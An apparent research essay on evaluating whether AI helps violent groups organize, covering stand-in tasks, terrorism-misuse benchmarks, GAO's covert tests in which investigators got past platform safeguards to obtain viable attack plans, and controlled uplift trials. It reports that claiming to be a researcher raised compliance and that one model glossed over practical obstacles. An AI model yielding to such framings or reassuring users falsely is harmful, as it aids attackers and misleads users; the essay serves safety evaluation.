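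Managing money can matter as much as raising it. Members of a cell in Birmingham collected more than £13,000 in the name of a charity, kept most of it and then lost £9,000 trading currencies. Ordinary financial advice might have helped them more than better fundraising appeals.

A stand-in task could cover both by giving teams half the budget for a community event and asking them to raise the rest by a fixed date. The evaluator would record whether they could pay for everything, how many hours they worked and how many outsiders they asked for money. The results would apply only to groups that need more money than their members have. Donors would also know that the event was real and legal, so the task would not test whether AI can make a false cause believable.

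### Logistics

A group that can pay for what it needs still has to get everything to the right place on time. Oftedal describes how two men prepared for the attempted car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. In the last few months before the attacks, they rented a house, bought five used cars, made many smaller purchases and arranged their travel. Better logistics would have done little for that cell, because these preparations succeeded and still none of the bombs exploded.

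Researchers rarely record whether poor logistics ended a plot. START counts the plots that got no further than seeking weapons or other capabilities, but these probably include both plots in which people could not find what they wanted and plots in which the police arrested them while they were looking. The historical record therefore gives little idea of how much the success rate would rise if logistics improved.

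Software could help a group draw up lists, compare prices and rearrange a schedule after a late delivery. But someone still has to collect, store and carry the goods, and a seller can refuse an order or report it. CSIS says that stress, inexperience and "logistical incompetence" ruin many attacks and that AI cannot eliminate these problems. CSIS is probably right about stress but too pessimistic about how much AI can help with planning, since software can track tasks and deadlines well.

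Developers already test AI agents (models working by themselves) on running simulated businesses and completing professional assignments. A high score on such a test suggests that a model could do some of a group's planning, but it is not a direct measure of uplift. A simulated business usually rewards profit over a long period, while a cell needs a complete set of supplies by a particular date. Professional assignments usually come with clear instructions, but a group has to work out for itself what it needs. People using a model may also do worse than the model does alone, as novices did in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues.

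Average scores on single errands can also understate how much AI improves a plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan involves 20 errands that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 97% of the time. The plan then works about 54% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each errand to 99%, the plan works about 82% of the time. A test of single errands would show an improvement of only two percentage points, so the evaluator should score the whole plan.

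Researchers could ask teams to equip a street fair with goods from shops that the researchers run. Some deliveries would arrive late or contain the wrong item, so the teams would have to change their plans. Volunteers would collect everything themselves, and a team would succeed if the complete set was in place by the deadline. The researchers would also count hours worked and outsiders contacted, and could repeat the task with smaller teams to see how many people AI replaces.

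A computer simulation of the same fair would be much cheaper and could run hundreds of times with agents alone. Comparing the two would show how much of AI's advantage remains when people have to carry things. Neither version would include a supplier who becomes suspicious unless the researchers added one. Without one, the test would reward placing more orders, even though each order might expose a real group.

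### Operational security

Detection ends more recorded plots than any other cause, so help with operational security could matter more than help with any other function. Operational security is also the hardest function to test responsibly, because volunteers should not learn how to hide from the police. A harmless concealment game measures whether people follow simple rules, without teaching them anything about investigations.

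For example, each team of four could spend three weeks organizing a surprise party for a colleague. The researchers would give every team the same few rules, such as not mentioning the date to outsiders. Observers would see some of each team's everyday communication and try to guess when and where the party will be. The researchers would record each broken rule and whether the observers guessed correctly.

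The evaluator should divide the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them. A team that breaks a rule in 8 of 400 messages has an error rate of 2%, while one that breaks it in 5 of 100 has a rate of 5%. The total still matters, because each error gives the observers another clue. If AI lets a team send fewer messages, the team's total could fall while its error rate stays the same.

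A written quiz would be a poor substitute for the game. The group that the FBI arrested in California in December 2025 talked a lot about security but failed to practice it. AI might remind people of their own rules or flag conflicts between two parts of a plan, but it cannot stop someone from boasting to a friend.

Friends and relatives are important observers in real cases, so the game would be more realistic if some observers knew the volunteers well enough to notice a change in their behavior. The game would still be much easier than keeping a violent plot secret, because volunteers face no consequences for a slip and no professional investigator is looking for one. Evaluators should publish only the overall results, since details of which advice reduced errors could help a real group.

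### The records that AI use leaves

A group that uses AI to make fewer mistakes may also create new evidence against itself. In Florida, a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. According to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted the FBI. Detectives compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent her, and he later pleaded guilty to three charges.

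A second alert concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who planned to kill his eight-year-old son. Uçar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!* that the farmer had shared his plans with ChatGPT over two months. The chatbot's safety system raised an alarm that reached the FBI, according to Barić (2026) in *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*.

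AI use can also become evidence after an attack. CSIS cites reports that Indian investigators' charges over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi included a suspect's use of ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosives. That evidence may help convict him, but it did not prevent the bombing. Evaluators should therefore distinguish AI use that exposes a plot early enough to stop it from AI use that only helps the prosecution.

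These cases show that AI use can expose a plotter, but not how often it does. They became public because someone noticed, and nobody knows how many similar conversations went unreported. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, but its count also leaves out any plots that remain hidden.

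The two men OpenAI reported were also unusually easy to identify as dangerous, because they described whom they wanted to kill. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), OpenAI says it may contact the police when its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A request for a budget or a delivery schedule might reveal no threat. Requests for organizational help may therefore trigger fewer alerts than these cases suggest, though the stored conversations could still become evidence.

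Providers can also see only what passes through their own services. CSIS counted 368,944 downloadable text-generation models on a single model-sharing site in May 2026. An estimate of exposure for a commercial chatbot would not apply to a model that someone runs on their own computer.

The risk of exposure from using AI can cancel the benefit of making fewer mistakes. Suppose a group makes four mistakes during a plot, and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The group stays hidden about 66% of the time. If AI reduces the number of mistakes to two, that rises to 81%, but the gain disappears if using AI adds a separate 19% chance of exposure.

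A provider could estimate part of this risk by having its staff hold fictional planning conversations and measuring how many reach a human reviewer and how quickly. The conversations should include ordinary organizational requests as well as open threats. The results would give evaluators a better starting point than a few publicized arrests, though they would not show whether the police would act on a report.

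The estimate also needs to account for the human contact that AI replaces. Someone who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have told a friend, who might have called the police. Using AI lowers the group's risk of detection only if telling the friend was more likely to expose it than the chatbot conversation is.

### Matching the task to the group

Evaluators should decide which tests to run first based on the kind of group they are considering. For a cell of four friends with enough savings for a simple attack, logistics and operational security deserve more attention than fundraising. A group that wants to grow or acquire an unusual weapon may depend much more on recruitment and money.

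| Function | Stand-in task | Outcome | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Recruit unpaid volunteers for eight weeks of tiring work and ask them to keep a harmless secret | Recruits still attending in the last week per 100 people approached; share who keep the secret | Volunteers risk far less than members of a violent group |
| Financing | Raise half the budget for a community event and manage all of it | Whether the team can pay for everything by the deadline; hours worked and outsiders asked | Many small cells already have enough money, and donors trust a legal cause |
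| Logistics | Equip a street fair despite late and incorrect deliveries | Whether the complete set arrives on time; hours worked, outsiders contacted and smallest successful team | Suppliers have no reason to become suspicious |
| Operational security | Keep a surprise party secret from observers for three weeks | Broken rules per opportunity and in total; whether observers guess the date and place | Mistakes cost nothing, no professional investigates, and the game omits the records that AI use leaves |

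## Testing what models will give a person who asks

Stand-in tasks need volunteers, weeks of work and a fair amount of money. A far cheaper method is to send a model a list of harmful requests, grade the answers and compare them with web search results. Testers can run the same list on every new model and cover many kinds of help at once. But these tests don't require anyone to use the answers.

### Willingness and capability

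Willingness is whether a model answers a harmful request. Evaluators usually report it as a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Capability is how useful its answers can be.

Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to each of two models. Model A answers 60 of them, but only six of its answers are more helpful than a web search. Model B answers ten, and nine of those are more helpful than a search. An evaluator who reported only refusals would wrongly rank Model B as safer, even though it gives more real help.

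The distinction matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot recall them. Once someone has removed the safeguards, only the model's capability limits the help it gives.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, published what it describes as the first AI benchmark built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presents the results of a pilot that graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models. Four were closed models, available only through their developers' services, and 23 were open-weight. The pilot included, as a worst case, two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed.

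The pilot took its requests from a taxonomy of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them. Testers framed each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated harmful purpose, and with a claim to be doing research. They sent each version as a single question in English and did not follow up or try again after a refusal.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. If the full refusals gave no help, roughly a quarter of the responses that were not full refusals added little to a search.

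The two altered models, which had no safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raised the average compliance rate slightly. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61%. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Apart from the two altered models, two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest.

Compliance rose from 17% when the user admitted a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. Anyone can make that claim, and a chatbot usually cannot check it.

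Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, partly because real users can ask follow-up questions. That is probably right when a user keeps rephrasing a refused request, but a longer conversation can also make a model more likely to refuse. Gizmodo describes a test in which Claude refused to say where to buy knives in a particular city because the same user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and a map of a school. In a benchmark of single questions, the knife question would have looked like ordinary shopping. Claude withheld practical help in 49 of the test's 72 cases.

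### Why models refuse some subjects more than others

In the pilot, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. This difference is the pilot's most relevant result for organizational help. One explanation is that developers built their safeguards around the dangers they expected and neglected the rest. Another is that organizational requests are vaguer and look more like requests for ordinary advice.

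The next table adds three other subjects that models seldom refused. Its last column is a rough judgment about each subject and is not part of the pilot's results.

| Subject of the request | Share refused | Could it pass for an ordinary request? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | about 80% | Rarely |
| Improvised chemical weapons | about a third | Rarely |
| Edged weapons | about a third | Often |
| Acquiring firearms | about a third | Often, where buying them is legal |
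| Operational security | about a third | Often |
| Agentic planning and autonomous operations | about a third | Often |

Vagueness does not easily explain the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons, which suggests a real gap in the safeguards. Models seem to refuse requests about the best-known danger but miss several others, some of them technical, so they are not simply refusing technical requests and answering organizational ones.

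The published compliance rate for operational security fits both explanations. If the three framings were equally common, a model that refused every such request when the user admitted a harmful purpose, and answered all the others, would comply two-thirds of the time. So would a model that ignored the stated purpose and refused a third of requests at random. Separate rates for each combination of subject and framing would distinguish these two models, and a high rate for openly harmful requests would be much stronger evidence of neglected safeguards.

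The pilot may also have used few distinct requests. It collected about 92 responses per model, or three to four for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. Since testers framed each request in three ways, the pilot may have tested some kinds of misuse with little more than one basic request. Slightly vaguer wording could then change the rate for a whole kind of misuse.

Evaluators could separate the explanations by pairing every harmful request with a similar harmless one. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of requests related to national security and public safety, does this, for example by pairing a request for instructions to make a nerve agent with one about making aspirin. An organizational version could pair a request to keep an attack secret with a request to keep a surprise party secret. If a model gave both users the same general advice, it would have failed to react to the stated purpose but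 added nothing specific to the attack.

Graded scores would also help. *XGUARD* (2025) criticizes benchmarks that label answers only as harmful or harmless, and grades extremist content by severity instead. The same approach would suit questions about operational security, where a reminder to be discreet and a detailed plan tailored to one group could both count as compliance under a binary label.

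Both explanations are probably partly right. Even if vagueness explains most of the difference, the answers may still help a violent group, and better safeguards would be hard to build. A developer can tell a model to refuse almost everything about making explosives because few people have a good reason to ask, but many people have good reasons to ask for help with schedules, budgets and private messages, so the model can't refuse all of those requests.

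Suppose one in a million requests for help keeping a plan private comes from a violent group. A filter that stopped half of the dangerous requests and 1% of the others would refuse about 20,000 ordinary requests for each dangerous one it blocked. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why developers may tolerate a higher compliance rate for organizational requests. The pilot's headline results don't include separate rates for recruitment or financing, so they cover only part of what a group needs.

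### Whether a search engine would do as well

The pilot had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. Graders then scored how much the model's answer added to what the agent found. This comparison addressed a common objection to such tests, that a determined person could have found the same information online.

By this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate and usable instructions. These counts depend on how many questions were asked, since each one gives a model another chance to produce such an answer. They still show that the objection does not hold for everything the models provided.

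The baseline probably overstates what a beginner could find without a chatbot, because a beginner may search badly and be unable to tell good information from bad, so the pilot may understate what a chatbot adds for that person. The same baseline understates what a group can already do if it uses an older downloaded model. Organizational advice is also harder to grade than technical advice. A chemist can check whether a procedure is correct, but experts may disagree about whether a suggestion would keep four frightened people together.

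Adam Hadley, who directs the nonprofit, replies that people who raise the search-engine objection wrongly assume that a single piece of information would be decisive. In a long conversation, a chatbot might correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt and encourage the user to continue, and these small effects could add up. His argument is plausible, especially when the user is working alone, because a search engine does not respond to a user's doubts. But a pilot that uses only single questions cannot test it.

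Longer conversations need a different kind of benchmark. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes one that grades whole conversations and checks AI graders' judgments against experts'. It was developed with experts from the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online. The benchmark could show whether a chatbot encourages violence as a conversation goes on, but measuring whether the conversation made someone better at planning violence would require another test.

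### What changed in October

By October 2026 the nonprofit had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed. In some requests, the user began by plainly claiming to be a terrorist who intended mass harm.

In October, three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. This result is not comparable with July's, when a third of responses gave usable help, because the October figure is a share of models and the July figure is a share of responses.

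A strict rule that fails a model for one complete answer can fail models that very rarely give one. If 200 of the requests concern mass-casualty subjects and a model has a 0.5% chance of answering each one completely, it has about a 63% chance of failing. Such a rule makes sense when one answer could enable a catastrophe. It is less informative about organizational help, where a single answer seldom matters so much and a model's weaknesses may appear only in its overall score.

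The share that failed also depends on which models the testers chose. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), every model whose safeguards had been removed failed. If 40 of 130 models had been modified in this way, the failure rate among the others would have been about 42%.

One comparison avoids this problem because it involves two versions of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. The altered version gave detailed answers about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalization, which the original had refused to give. The original's safeguards evidently covered some organizational requests as well as weapons. But the fall in score measures willingness to answer, and a small model from 2024 may have little useful to add about any of these subjects.

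On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the researchers also found more than 29,000 collections advertising uncensored or unprotected models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, they found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they tested. Meta said it evaluates its models for safety and prohibits harmful uses. Hugging Face said it moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the nonprofit's recommendations could undermine open research.

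### The government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, tested whether its investigators could get a complete attack plan from AI platforms rather than answers to separate questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the tests, which were run covertly in spring 2026 on the four most-used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

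All four produced a plan that GAO considered viable, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards responded in every test, but the investigators overcame them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts were safe to verify.

Much of the content was organizational. Every plan included specific places to attack, and three gave a date, a time or a season. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that both bombing plans included advice on avoiding police attention, and that one gave a timeline for the preparations. A test limited to how weapons work would have missed this material. But GAO judged each plan as a whole, so its verdict does not separate the value of the logistics from that of the technical instructions.

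GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms combined it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. This speed answers the search-engine objection better than a claim that the models revealed secrets would, because faster preparation can leave the police less time to notice a plot.

However, the benefit may be modest. The cell in the earlier example had a 30% chance of staying hidden through four months of preparation. Saving three weeks of research would raise that chance to about 37%. The gain would be smaller if the group would have spent those weeks reading at home, which exposes it less than buying supplies or meeting people.

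GAO also ran each platform only once. All four attempts produced a plan, which is enough to show a weakness but not to estimate a success rate reliably. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of producing a viable plan, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time. GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan, and one attempt each would have been too few to rank the platforms reliably.

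Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of protection to catch misuse. According to ABC News, all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The results may therefore be out of date, but only repeating the tests could show whether the changes worked. GAO withheld the details from the public and shared its findings with the companies on request, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

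*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that GAO still concluded that the technology is potentially dangerous in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk. The tests are better evidence for the concern about safeguards than for any particular estimate of the risk.

### What graded answers leave out

Neither the benchmark nor the covert tests measured what a typical attacker would achieve with the answers. No one tried to use the answers models gave in the benchmark. GAO's investigators worked with the platforms for hours, but they were professionals who could consult experts, and GAO notes that the time needed can vary with the user's experience.

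A comparison group of people working without AI would also make the results easier to interpret. The benchmark uses automated searches to represent a person without AI, but these do not show how well that person would plan. GAO describes no team that attempted the same plans without AI, so its "weeks or months" is an estimate. Neither test can show how many fewer people a group would need with AI, because neither compares teams of different sizes.

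The tests also stop before the stages at which most recorded plots fail. Nobody in them had to trust a new recruit, buy anything from a wary seller or keep a secret from relatives for months. An expert can judge whether a plan could work, but not whether the people following it would be caught first. The tests don't show how often a provider would report the user, either.

Some organizational help may contain nothing a grader would mark as harmful. A model that reminds four people of their tasks every morning reveals no dangerous information and may never receive a request it should refuse. The reminders could still prevent the missed delivery or forgotten task that would have ended the plot. Researchers have to watch people use such help to find out how much it matters.

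## Running controlled trials with groups

Researchers can test whether AI makes a group more capable by running an uplift trial with whole groups instead of individuals. In the closest trials so far, participants wrote attack plans or product ideas. These trials offer lessons about method, but no participant had to buy supplies, replace a member or keep a secret.

### RAND's planning cells

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that RAND ran with language models available in summer 2023. Twelve cells of three researchers each played violent groups planning a biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult, and gave each to three cells. One of those cells could use only the internet, and the other two could also use one of two models, A or B. The cells had seven weeks, and each member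 could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then scored the plans again. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). It penalizes lopsided plans. For example, scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, while 5 and 1 give 2.2.

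| Average score | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Overall, the cells with AI averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the cells without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the 7 points that RAND considered satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

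The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Its published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed about ten times as many cells to detect a difference of 0.22 points.

The study's operational scores come closest to measuring organizational help. Cells with model A scored 0.88 points higher than cells without AI, doing better in three scenarios and equally well in the fourth. With only four cells in each group, the difference may well be due to chance (p = 0.14), and it is not clear from the chat logs that the better ideas came from the model. A combined score can also hide an operational gain. One of these cells scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was only 2.37.

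A cell's members seemed to matter more than its access to AI. RAND added three cells to one scenario, all with AI. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. RAND attributes the third cell's biology score mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers. The 5.24 is somewhat inflated, because only four experts graded that plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

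### Developers' planning trials

Later trials by Anthropic found more uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each arm had eight to ten contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

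*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, MIT, 2026) reports the results as ratios. The average score with Claude Opus 4 was 2.5 times the score without AI. The ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 1.7 and 1.5, and neither was statistically significant. An earlier trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic published, found a significant ratio of 2.1. The gap between 2.1 and 1.5 suggests how much results can vary when each arm has so few people.

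Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to better models. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's cells had three members with relevant experience, seven weeks to read, and models that sometimes refused to help. Anthropic's contractors had two days, apparently worked individually, and used a model without safeguards. A person with little time may gain more from a chatbot than a team with time to read the literature.

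Meta also ran a trial in which people planned chemical or biological attacks, and it found no significant uplift. Graders considered detection as well as accuracy, detail and the chance of success, so the trial partly covered operational security. Vaccaro and colleagues could not find the trial's sample size or data.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder exercise for Claude Mythos Preview. Ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. Outside experts did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group without AI, so "uplifted" reflects the experts' opinion of how much the model contributed.

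In Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, expert testers described the model as very strong at logistics and operational planning. But when Anthropic's own science fellows used it, their plans had significant operational gaps. The model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem until someone challenged it. Users who knew what to challenge caught more of its errors, and the others carried them forward. The experts' praise is therefore a poor guide to what a group of beginners would achieve.

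The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists with PhDs worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. AI seems to have made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise, but there were only five teams, and none worked without it.

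| Trial | Participants | Time | Comparison without AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 models | 12 cells of three | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Yes | Viability 0.94 times as high with AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 people per arm | Up to two days | Yes | Scores 2.5 times as high with AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 10 biologists | Up to 16 hours | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
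| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 5 teams of biologists and AI specialists | 16 hours | None described | Generalists' work hard to tell from specialists' |

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It objects that this conclusion depends on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological testing.

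### Whether AI can replace a colleague

The best evidence on whether AI can do a team member's work comes from business. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, first released as a working paper in 2025, is a field experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, they each spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Evaluators rated the quality of the proposals without knowing which ones involved AI.

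The table gives the average quality of each arm's proposals, in standard deviations above those of people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Given the published errors, the lone worker with AI may have done anywhere from 0.09 standard deviations worse than the pair to 0.35 better. AI added only 0.15 standard deviations for people who already had a colleague, and that gain was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to lone workers came from doing what a colleague would otherwise have done, though they call this figure indicative.

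If the same were true of violent groups, some could manage with one fewer trusted member. But the experiment also found that a colleague still helped in some ways. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with about 6% for people working alone without AI. People working alone with AI were not significantly more likely to reach the top tenth than those working alone without it. A group attempting something very difficult may need good judgment and an exceptional result more than a better average.

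Developing product ideas is also a weak stand-in for covert work. Participants produced a written proposal, which a chatbot can largely write by itself, and nobody had to build anything or pay for it. Most partners barely knew each other and met by video for one day, so they had little time to become loyal, get bored or fall out. Adding a second person could slow the work down but carried no risk of betrayal. Comparing one person with two also cannot show whether four people with AI could do the work of twelve.

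When one member of a planned pair did not take part in the experiment, the researchers gave the other person an individual assignment. This was sensible for a one-day workshop, but in a longer trial of how well groups stay together, losing a member is part of the result. Dropping broken groups would remove the failures the trial is meant to count.

### Designing a longer trial

A better stand-in would be a harmless project that takes several weeks and can clearly fail. For example, groups could build small floats for a carnival parade. Each group would have six weeks and $1,500, and would have to keep its theme secret from a rival team that tries to guess it. The researchers could proceed as follows:

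1. **Describe the attacker.** Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down what kind of violent group the volunteers represent and which tools that group already has. James Zhang compares this to the analysis plan that medical researchers write before a trial, because it stops evaluators from choosing convenient assumptions afterwards.
2. **Recruit groups of friends.** Four people who already know one another resemble a cell of old friends better than four strangers do.
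3. **Assign whole groups at random.** If only one member had AI, the others would soon benefit from its answers too. Some arms have four people and some have two. For the smaller arms, the researchers randomly choose which two of the four friends take part, so that the pairs come from the same kind of group.
4. **Create the same difficulties for everyone.** A supplier delivers a wrong part in the second week. In the third week, one randomly chosen member leaves, and the group has to find and brief a replacement. The rival team may offer the newcomer a small reward for revealing the theme.
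5. **Keep the rival team's work equal.** It sees the same kinds of clues about every group, such as purchases from a shop that the researchers run, and does not know which groups have AI.
6. **Fix the scoring in advance.** A group succeeds if its float passes a published checklist, is ready on the day, stays within budget, and the rivals pick the wrong theme from a list of twelve. Groups that give up or break up count as failures.

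A rival team that guesses blindly will be right one time in twelve, so a group that keeps its secret perfectly would still fail about 8% of the time. This lowers the success rate equally in every arm of the trial. The researchers should also record hours worked, outsiders contacted and the date each float was finished.

The different group sizes can show how many people AI replaces. Suppose the success rates were as follows:

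| Group size | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 8% | 20% |
| Four people | 20% | 35% |

In this invented result, two people with AI succeed as often as four people without it, so AI has replaced two people at this standard of work. A trial with only four-person groups would have shown the 15-point gain, but not that a smaller group was enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend another arm in which the AI works alone. If the AI alone does as well as people using it, those people may only be passing on its answers. They may also make the answers worse, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them. A language model cannot build a float, but it could make every decision while hired helpers follow its instructions exactly.

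### How many groups a trial needs

Such a trial needs a lot of people because each group counts as only one result. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in success from 20% to 35% among groups of four. The number of groups in each arm, *n*, is approximately:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35, and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of wrongly finding a difference if AI made none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives about 138 groups per arm, or 1,104 people across both arms.

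Other reasonable designs need even more people.

| Design | Groups per arm | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four with and without AI, 80% power | 138 | 1,104 |
| The same with 95% power | 228 | 1,824 |
| The same with 80% power, if 30% of the groups without AI secretly use it | 297 | 2,376 |
| Four arms, with pairs as well as groups of four, 80% power | 138 | 1,656 |
| Showing that pairs with AI do at most ten points worse than groups of four without it, 80% power | 198 | 1,188 |

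Cheating by the groups assigned to work without AI is a serious problem because AI is built into many ordinary tools. If 30% of these groups used it anyway and gained the full benefit, the success rate in their arm would rise from 20% to 24.5%. The difference between the two arms would shrink from 15 points to 10.5, and the trial would need more than twice as many groups to detect it.

The last row covers the claim that matters most for group size, that pairs with AI are as capable as groups of four without it. If both succeed 20% of the time in a small trial, their true success rates could still be far apart. The researchers have to decide before the trial how much worse the pairs can do and still count as equally capable. With a margin of five percentage points instead of ten, they would need about 790 groups per arm.

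Paying each of the 1,104 people in the simplest design $20 an hour for 60 hours would cost about $1.3 million in wages alone. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* likewise estimates that a large enough uplift study would cost millions of dollars, and that developing a benchmark would cost tens to hundreds of thousands.

Researchers can save some money by making groups more alike. Mouton and colleagues suggest giving participants the same background information and matching the skills in each team. A detailed quality score also usually requires fewer groups than a simple record of success or failure, but detecting small effects is still expensive. The Procter & Gamble experiment had 115 pairs without AI and 126 with it, whereas reliably detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 pairs per arm.

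Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have 95% power, because missing a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm. They suggest planning for the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That threshold is too high for organizational help. If 5% of groups succeed without AI, 80 groups per arm would be enough to detect a rise to 25% with 95% power. The same trial would have only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, although a doubling of successful plots would be very serious.

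### How group trials can mislead

Even a large trial may be too short. A six-week trial lasts less than half the median planning time of about 95 days in the American cases that James Zhang examined. Groups may need longer to learn to use AI well, and serious quarrels may not begin until the novelty has worn off. A short trial could therefore miss some of AI's benefits and some of the problems it cannot solve.

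The volunteers are paid to stay, so AI that helps groups hold together would have little to improve. Committed extremists might also work harder than paid volunteers. Whom the volunteers represent matters too. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that evaluators should worry more about help for experts than for novices. Results from friends building a float may likewise not apply well to an experienced organization.

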